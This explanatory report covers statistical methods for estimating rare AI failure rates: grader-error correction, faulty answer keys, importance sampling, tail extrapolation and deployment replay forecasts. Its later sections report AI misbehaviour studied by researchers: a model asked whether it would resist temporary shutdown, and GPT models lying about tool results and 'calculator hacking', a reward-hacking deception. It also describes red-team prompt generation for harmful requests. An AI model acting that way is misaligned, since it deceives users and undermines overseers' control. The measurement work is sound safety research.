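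NIST's *New Report* summarises a method that the US standards agency published in February 2026. Testers using it first decide whether to measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions or its accuracy on all similar questions. Collecting more answers to the same questions can make the first estimate as precise as they like, but not the second.

The agency's statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The AI models the agency tested averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about data, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic questions. On the penguin test, their answers to any one question were more consistent but their scores varied more between questions, so repeating a question adds less information there.

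### When most alarms are false

A grader that is right 99.9% of the time can still be useless for measuring a rare failure. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and its grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. In a million answers, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real failures and about 1,000 good answers. Only about 8% of the flagged answers are real failures, and the apparent error rate is about 11 times the true one.

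If the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate:

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is correct. But a tester who thought the false alarm rate was 0.09% would get an estimate about twice as high, and one who thought it was 0.11% would get a negative number.

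Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty about the grader affects the result. Rewritten for error rates, their formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − m)² a(1 − a)/G + m² d(1 − d)/F] / (d − a)²

where f is the share of n answers that the grader flags, a is the false alarm rate measured on G good answers, and d is the detection rate measured on F failures. People have to label the good answers and the failures.

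The correction works well when failures are common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader accepts 30% of answers in a test, and about 200 human labels are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within five percentage points. When failures are rare, the false alarm term dominates. To estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, people would have to label about 12 million good answers. They could get the same precision by grading one million answers themselves and counting the failures.

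Real tests have run into this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue came out below zero, because one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover failures from a flag rate of zero.

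Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,090 flagged answers, find 90 real failures, and divide by the 90% detection rate to get the correct total of 100. This removes the false alarms, but the tester still needs to know what share of failures the grader misses.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. That is sensible for common errors, but if one answer in 10,000 is a failure, a representative sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The tester has to add known failures to the sample, and the grader's measured detection rate will be too high if those are easier to spot than real ones.

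### Wrong answer keys

If 1% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time, and collecting more answers to the same questions won't lower that rate.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples of questions from 15 popular tests. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. On most of the tests, bad questions or wrong answer keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The method can miss a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key.

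Some of the remaining failures were real and surprisingly basic. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" refers to, most of the models said the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. The faulty questions had made these failures easy to dismiss as noise.

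Label errors can account for much of a good model's remaining error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 10,980 difficult images and found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' recorded errors were on images its checks flagged as mislabelled. Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that label errors also spread when developers build new tests from old ones, so a model that fails the same question on two tests may only have been marked wrong twice because of the same label error.

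In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures on three physics tests and found the model at fault in only four. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

But the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and those are the questions most likely to have a wrong answer key. They would never have reviewed a sound question that the model fails half the time. Removing bad questions only from the model's failures also inflates its score, because any bad questions it happened to be marked correct on stay in the test.

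Testers can avoid many of these mistakes by generating questions from a template and calculating the answers with a formula. A mistake in the formula could still spoil thousands of questions, but a person can check one formula much more carefully than 100,000 answers.

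## How can sampling be aimed at likely failures without biasing the estimate?

A tester can run most tests where failures are likely, as long as the final calculation gives each result the weight it would have in real use. This can cut the number of tests tenfold or more. But the tester needs some idea of where the failures are. If there is a kind of failure that nobody looked for, the estimate can be far too low with no sign of a problem.

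### Dividing the prompts into groups

The simplest approach is stratified sampling, which divides the prompts into groups, or strata, and tests each separately. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic consists of questions about drug doses, and the model fails on 20% of those and 0.01% of everything else. Its overall error rate is then 0.21%.

If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random, about 100 will be dose questions. The standard error will be about 0.046 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from those 100 questions. With stratified sampling, the tester instead decides how many prompts to draw from each stratum and combines the results:

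estimate = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of traffic and p̂ₕ is the failure rate measured in it. The squared standard error is Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ, where nₕ is the number of tests in the stratum and Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) is the standard deviation of a single result. For a fixed total number of tests, the standard error is smallest when

nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ

This rule is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In the example, Wₕ × Sₕ is 0.004 for dose questions and 0.0099 for the rest, so about 29% of the tests should be dose questions:

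| Plan for 10,000 tests | Dose questions | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 100 | 0.046 |
| Strata in proportion to traffic | 100 | 0.041 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,878 | 0.014 |

Random sampling would need about 11 times as many tests to match the last row. Most of the reduction comes from testing more dose questions, since dividing the prompts into strata hardly helps on its own. The other prompts still get 71% of the tests because they make up 99% of traffic, so even a small error in their estimated failure rate matters.

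With this plan, the tester expects only 0.7 failures among the 7,122 other prompts, and about half the time there will be none. When there are none, the usual formula treats the failure rate on those prompts as exactly zero and gives a standard error of 0.0075 points, about half the true figure. By the rule of three, that failure rate could be as high as 0.042%.

### What if the groups are wrong?

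*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased however badly the prompts are divided into strata, as long as the tester draws at random within each stratum and tests at least one prompt from each.

Poorly chosen strata waste tests. Suppose the filter that picks out dose questions misses half of them and flags an equal number of harmless questions. Even with the best allocation for these strata, the saving falls from 11-fold to 1.6-fold, because half of the risky questions are now among the other 99% of prompts. If the strata are unrelated to failure and the tester still puts 29% of tests in the small stratum, the standard error rises to 0.054 points, which is higher than with random sampling.

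Misjudging a question type's share of traffic is more serious because it biases the estimate. If dose questions are 2% of traffic but a tester assumes 1%, they will estimate an error rate of about 0.21% instead of the true 0.41%, however many tests they run.

The tester also has to guess the failure rates before choosing the allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this with a small pilot of ten cases from each stratum, then adds half a success and half a failure to the counts so that a stratum with no failures doesn't appear perfect. This adjustment is sensible when failures are common, but too cautious here. If two of ten dose questions fail and none of ten others do, the estimated failure rate for the others is 4.5% instead of 0.01%. Only about 2% of the remaining tests then go to dose questions, and the saving is about 2.4-fold. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead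 keeps updating the allocation as results come in.

Instead of running a pilot, Liu, Liu and colleagues have a smaller model answer every question ten times, then sort the questions into strata by how much its answers disagree in meaning. On four ordinary benchmarks, this reduced the number of human labels needed by 22.9% on average. The gain is small partly because errors are common on these benchmarks, and partly because the method adds a safety margin of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which itself can never exceed 0.5. The least certain stratum therefore gets at most about 1.7 times as many tests per question as the most certain.

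### Weighting each result

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual prompts or answers. Let P(z) be the probability of a case z in the original distribution and p(z) the chance that it fails. The tester draws cases from a different distribution, Q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by Q(z) leaves the error rate unchanged:

m = Σ P(z) p(z) = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × p(z)

The tester can therefore draw from Q, count each failure as P(z)/Q(z), called the importance weight, instead of 1, and divide the total by the number of draws. In the example, if 28.8% of draws are dose questions instead of 1%, each failure on one counts as 0.01/0.288, or about 0.035. A failure on any other prompt counts as 0.99/0.712, or about 1.39. In 10,000 draws, the tester expects 576 failures on dose questions and 0.7 on others, for a weighted total of 21. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct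 rate of 0.21%.

The estimate is unbiased if Q gives some probability to every case that could fail. Its variance is

(1/n) × (Σ P(z)² p(z)/Q(z) − m²)

A failure that is much rarer under Q than under P has a very large weight, so a single one can dominate the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues had this problem when they weighted individual questions. Their small model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the larger model, and the resulting large weights made the estimate less accurate than one from random sampling.

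If every case either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal draws only failing cases, in proportion to their probability under P. Every draw then has a weight equal to the failure rate m, so the variance is zero. Building this proposal requires already knowing which cases fail and what m is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that methods for approximating this proposal need to find many failures first.

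Three recent methods approach this problem differently, and they measure different things:

| Method | What is random | What the tester needs | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Prompt and answer | Queries, a prompt template and correct answers | Error rate of a majority vote over all versions of one problem |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer only | The model's weights and a grader | Chance of a harmful answer to one exact prompt |
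| RARETRAP | Prompt, and sometimes answer | Queries and a severity score | Share of artificial prompts whose answers reach a given severity |

### Learning which prompts fail

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal from the failures it finds. Each version of a school mathematics problem is a list of features, such as a name, a fraction and a length. At first, all values of a feature are equally likely. The method draws a batch of versions and takes a majority vote on each. It then calculates how often each value appears among the failures, using importance weights to correct for the current proposal, and makes values that are common among the failures more likely in the next batch.

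Each of the ten rounds moves the proposal only a tenth of the way towards the new pattern, so about 35% of each feature's final distribution still comes from the original even spread. The method then mixes the learned proposal with the original distribution, draws more cases if necessary and calculates the weighted failure rate.

The largest saving, 156-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit problem with 16 votes per version, was exceptional. With the same proportion of original draws (10%) and the largest number of votes tested for each model, the median saving across the 17 model-problem pairs was 4.6-fold, and the second largest was 17-fold. The method saved nothing on the popcorn problem, where Gemini's failures were the least concentrated. With four votes instead of 16, the saving on the fruit problem was only 1.06-fold.

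The method aims to draw each version in proportion to P(z) × p(z), which Kim and colleagues describe as the choice with the lowest variance. That is true only if each version always fails or never does. When failures are partly random, the lowest-variance choice is proportional to P(z) × √p(z). In the drug-dose example, drawing in proportion to P(z) × p(z) would make 95% of the draws dose questions, and the standard error would be 0.046 points, the same as for random sampling. The number of votes matters because voting makes failures more consistent, which brings the method's target closer to the lowest-variance choice.

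Drawing some samples from the original distribution also helps. If 30% of draws in that example come from ordinary traffic, the standard error falls to 0.018 points.

A tester who uses the method once may save less than the published figures. Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and total sample size and reported the savings from the best ones. They also kept only settings in which 98 to 100 of 100 repeated confidence intervals contained the true rate, which they knew from an exhaustive set of stored answers. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't check this.

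The learned proposal also treats the features as independent. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and 12 × 17, the proposal will waste draws on 35 × 17. This makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and look for rare answers. They make a copy of the model, alter its internal calculations so that harmful answers become more likely, and sample from the copy. A grader labels each answer, and the weight of a harmful one is

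probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

The tester can calculate both exactly from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times. Each time the copy gives that answer, the tester counts it as one thousandth of a failure.

Altering the copy more strongly produces more harmful answers, but they may be unlike those the original would give. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original. They choose the settings by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then use the same settings for every request.

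The method generally matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 answers would have a 95% chance of finding no failures. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions, and helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

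The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. A request with a true failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out.

Grading errors can also distort the estimate more than usual. If the altered copy gives a harmless answer that the original gives just as often, that answer has a weight of 1. In a sample of 1,000, wrongly counting that one answer as a failure would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, ten times a true failure rate of one in 10,000.

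Long answers are also difficult, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.1 for each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random choices unless the proposal is well designed. The thousands of tokens an agent writes during a task would be much harder to handle than a short reply.

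Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to build the altered copy, and these may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. They instead train the copy to make the failure more likely, without examples. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was included.

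Those events were simple, such as whether a particular token appears in the output, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. Because the events were simple, Yang and colleagues could obtain reliable true probabilities for comparison. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates of the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

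*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model instead of using an altered copy. The method pauses partway through the answers and moves effort towards unfinished ones that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The tester still needs access to the model's internals, because the method uses them to choose those answers.

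### Climbing through levels of severity

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs no access to the tested model's internals. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those prompts produces a very long answer, then one prompt in 100 produces a very long answer.

To create a prompt, RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. The tokens need not form a sentence. The main test measured how often an answer reached 20,000 tokens, a length that wastes computing time and money.

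The method begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and accepts a change only if the new answer is still above the cut-off. This produces another 1,000 prompts, which follow roughly the original distribution but only among prompts above the cut-off. The method again keeps the top tenth and repeats until enough answers reach the target. With L levels and a share s of the last group at the target, the estimate is

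0.1ᴸ⁻¹ × s

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to reason at length, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The test took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such answer.

If the prompts in each group were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match it. But many prompts are slight variations of each other, so the true standard error is probably larger.

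On prompts built from one surrogate, the estimated share of ten open-weight models' answers that reached 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, and GPT-5.4's share was 1.3%. The open-weight models ran at temperature zero, so only the prompt was random, but the GPT and Claude models also sampled their answers at random.

These rates depend on the surrogate. For another Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, the rate was 54.5% on prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% on prompts built from another model's. The paper therefore describes its results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They can help compare models on the same artificial prompts, but a company can't use them to predict how often its customers will get runaway answers. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts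 in the Claude test, which also shows that the prompts are unlike ordinary requests.

In four configurations, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those checks. The method also needs a score with many levels, because it moves through intermediate cut-offs that a pass-or-fail grade doesn't provide.

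### Failures the sampling never reaches

All three methods can produce a low estimate that looks precise if they miss an entire group of failures. Suppose a model always fails on questions about tax and questions in Welsh, each of which makes up 0.1% of traffic, so the true error rate is 0.2%. A tester who has found only the tax failures builds a proposal that draws tax questions 90% of the time and Welsh ones once in a million draws.

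In 10,000 draws, there is a 99% chance that no Welsh question appears. The estimate will then be about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a reported standard error of only 0.0003 percentage points. The other 1% of the time, a Welsh question will usually appear once, with a weight of 1,000, and raise the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average 0.2% over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but almost every tester who uses it will get an estimate that is too low.

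Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even in a simple case. In their example, a system fails when a number drawn from a standard bell curve is above 4 or below −3, and the tester samples only around 4. The estimate will be about 1/44 of the true failure rate. Its measured relative error will still look small, because the samples give similar results and none come from the region below −3.

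The same problem affects methods that choose their own proposals. The cross-entropy method learns only from failures in its batches, so it won't concentrate on a weak spot that never appears in them. An altered copy of the model that complies readily with harmful requests may rarely refuse at first and then comply within the same answer, even if the original model sometimes does. RARETRAP's search follows answers that are already long, so it can miss prompts that lead to runaway answers if similar prompts all get short ones.

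Drawing a fraction λ of the sample from the original distribution is a partial guard, because no weight can then exceed 1/λ. In the tax and Welsh example, setting λ to 10% lowers the largest possible weight to 10 and the chance of seeing no Welsh question from 99% to about 36%. Setting λ to 30% lowers that chance to about 5%.

This protection depends on the number of ordinary draws. In a test with 10,000 draws and λ at 10%, about 1,000 are ordinary. If none of them reveals a new kind of failure, then by the rule of three an undiscovered kind could still affect up to 0.3% of traffic. A careful report would therefore give this limit on other failures alongside the 0.1% for tax questions.

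The limit also depends on how the mixing is done. Kim and colleagues mix complete prompts, so the limit of 1/λ applies. Angell and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at every token, which guarantees only a limit of 1/λ raised to the power of the number of tokens. For a 100-token answer and an equal blend, that limit is 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give any practical protection.

A tester can also build a second proposal from different examples and see whether the estimates agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the two proposals are unlikely to miss the same failures.

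Arief and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for some physical systems. They estimate the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure, which gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. This works if making a failing case more extreme always produces another failure, as might be true when the car in front brakes more suddenly. Prompts have no such order, since a model that gets 35 × 43 wrong may well get 36 × 44 right.

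### Estimating outputs that nobody can trigger

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next token. The models had one to four layers and ran at temperature zero, so only the input was random. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about four billion inputs but limited each method to 65,536.

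Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the token. The others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it and calculated how often that distribution would produce the token, so they didn't need to find an input that did. The best of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each record into two parts, treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones.

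Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. No search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate at about one in 2²⁵⁶, because hashes behave like random numbers.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) cast doubt on importance sampling's lead. The method often estimated the rarest tokens' probabilities as exactly zero because it found no input that produced those tokens. Wu and Hilton's scoring couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

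With a score that allows zeros, methods based on internal activity did better. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A new method by Parulekar and Liu, which moves up through levels much as RARETRAP does but within the model's internal activity, was closer to the truth on average but more erratic from token to token. It scored better or about the same when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better when underestimates counted much more. A developer worried about missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, though it doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

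## Can failure rates in deployment be forecast before release?

Before release, developers can often forecast the rates of a model's common failures to within a factor of two. Their forecasts for rare failures often miss by a factor of ten or more. Researchers at Anthropic have tested a method that estimates how likely the model is to fail on each prompt in a small test, then extrapolates to the worst prompts among many thousands more. Researchers at OpenAI have tested another, in which the new model answers messages from real conversations and they count the failures.

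### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive a million. The worst prompt in the million will probably be worse than any in the test, and the developer would like to know how much worse. Jones and colleagues first estimate the failure probability p of every test prompt. They convert each probability to the stretched score described earlier, s = −ln(−ln p), and keep only the ten highest. Then they fit a straight line:

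ln(share of prompts that score at least s) = as + b

The worst of n prompts should be roughly the top 1-in-n prompt, so setting the share to 1/n gives its forecast score:

s = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n.

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores run from the top 1-in-100 prompt to the top 1-in-1,000. Suppose those two prompts have failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same number. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so that number is two thirds:

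| Prompt | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.05 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.59 | 0.26 |

A developer who assumed that the probability itself would keep rising tenfold would forecast 0.1, 1 and then 10, which is impossible because a probability cannot be greater than 1.

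The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume the curve is a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces the line. They justify this by analogy with how steadily language models' prediction errors shrink during training. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the method still has to be tested against data.

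### How large were the errors?

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts, or 0.26 for a million prompts in the example. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability is above some threshold. If the line in the example continued, about one prompt in 47 million would fail more than half the time. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n prompts once:

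1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The main experiment used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. For most forecasts, the researchers used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to give one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. This method didn't require sampling answers, but it missed answers that gave the same information in other words.

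They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the results for tens of thousands of others. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, not just the top ten, and extrapolated from that. They call this the log-normal method. The table shows the typical factor by which each method missed, calculated from the average errors:

| Quantity | Ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
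|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 requests) | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal method did especially badly on behaviour frequency because it underestimated the failure probabilities of the worst prompts. A moderate error in those probabilities can cause an enormous error in the predicted number of prompts that cross a threshold.

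Using the ten highest scores is clearly better, but an average error of 47-fold is still large. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even errors of this size made little absolute difference. A developer who mistakes one in a billion for one in a million probably won't make a worse decision because of it.

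The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Forecasts of worst-query risk based on the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The method did much better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 requests. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about three for simply assuming that the worst request in the test would remain the worst. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which no request in the test succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did. But the task was also easier, because the larger set had at most 10,000 requests and the highest probabilities were already substantial. If the true probability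 is 0.6, for example, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of 1.7.

Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute, although the targeted sampling methods already described could reduce the amount. A developer can also stop sampling early for prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the log-normal method. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

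Even rough forecasts can help with some decisions. In another experiment, a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one to write attack prompts. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

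### When the line goes wrong

A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. In the example with two measured probabilities, if the top prompt's failure probability were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts would fall from 0.26 to 0.09. A top probability of 0.02 would raise the forecast to 0.49. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and the published method gives no margin of error.

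The method can also fail completely if the worst prompts are of a different kind from those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of the others. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing every prompt that always fails. If it does, every score in the test will be the same, and the developer will expect the worst prompt to fail once in a million attempts, however many prompts the model receives. But 100,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that fails every time. A narrow weak spot, such as Gemini's trouble with 35 × 43, could cause this kind of error.

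Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as the test set. If a chatbot is tested on 1,000 prompts and then receives a billion messages, the forecast has to cover a set a million times as large. The researchers expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking would require measuring failure probabilities on millions or billions of prompts.

The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source. If real users send different kinds of prompts, the forecast line may be accurate for prompts from that source but not for theirs.

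### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses real conversations to get closer to those the new model will have after release. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it. The forecast is the share of replies that fail. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, so the developer can measure how accurate the forecast was.

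The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The results therefore describe ordinary chat better than work by agents.

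GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about the results of a tool.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the replays and OpenAI's existing tests predicted this. The existing tests consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They covered nine kinds of harmful content, which gave 27 comparisons across three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%).

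Extremist content accounts for much of the difference. The existing tests found none from any of the models, so they predicted no direction, and the study counted this as wrong all three times. Without this category, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the existing tests in seven. The existing tests have a real weakness here, since a test that finds no failures can't reveal a trend, but they were not much worse in the other categories.

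The researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcome for only one model, GPT-5.4, which accounted for four of the 13 comparisons. The replays were correct in all four, and the existing tests were correct in two. For the earlier models, the researchers ran the replays after the results were available.

Even for GPT-5.4, some forecasts were registered after the model's release. The team registered one set on March 6, 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, which the main analysis uses. No one on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

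### Does it beat assuming no change?

The simplest forecast is that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The replays were more accurate than this in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but slightly less accurate on average by the study's main measure. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
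|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. They also suggested that the model would invent facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but it invented them more often.

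The study's measure gives common misbehaviours more weight, so invented facts and lying about tools largely decide the result. Leaving out the first would have put the replays ahead of the assumption of no change, and leaving out the second would have put them much further behind. One model and 20 categories aren't enough to show which method will do better next time.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of these, the replays were more accurate than assuming no change, compared with only three of the other nine. The result for the 11 is encouraging, because large changes matter most to a developer. However, looking only at these categories favours the replays, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also can't tell in advance which categories will change that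 much.

The forecasts were reasonably close across all the models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, such as forecasting 15 or about 7 failures when the true number is 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The real rates also changed over time, and in a typical category they varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions after release. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

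### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which is earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. A wrong impression about where a calculation came from rarely does much harm, but the behavior is a form of deception that OpenAI had not planned to test for.

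For GPT-5.4, the replays gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of conversations. At the real rate, even 100,000 replays would produce about 35 cases on average and would almost never produce only two or three.

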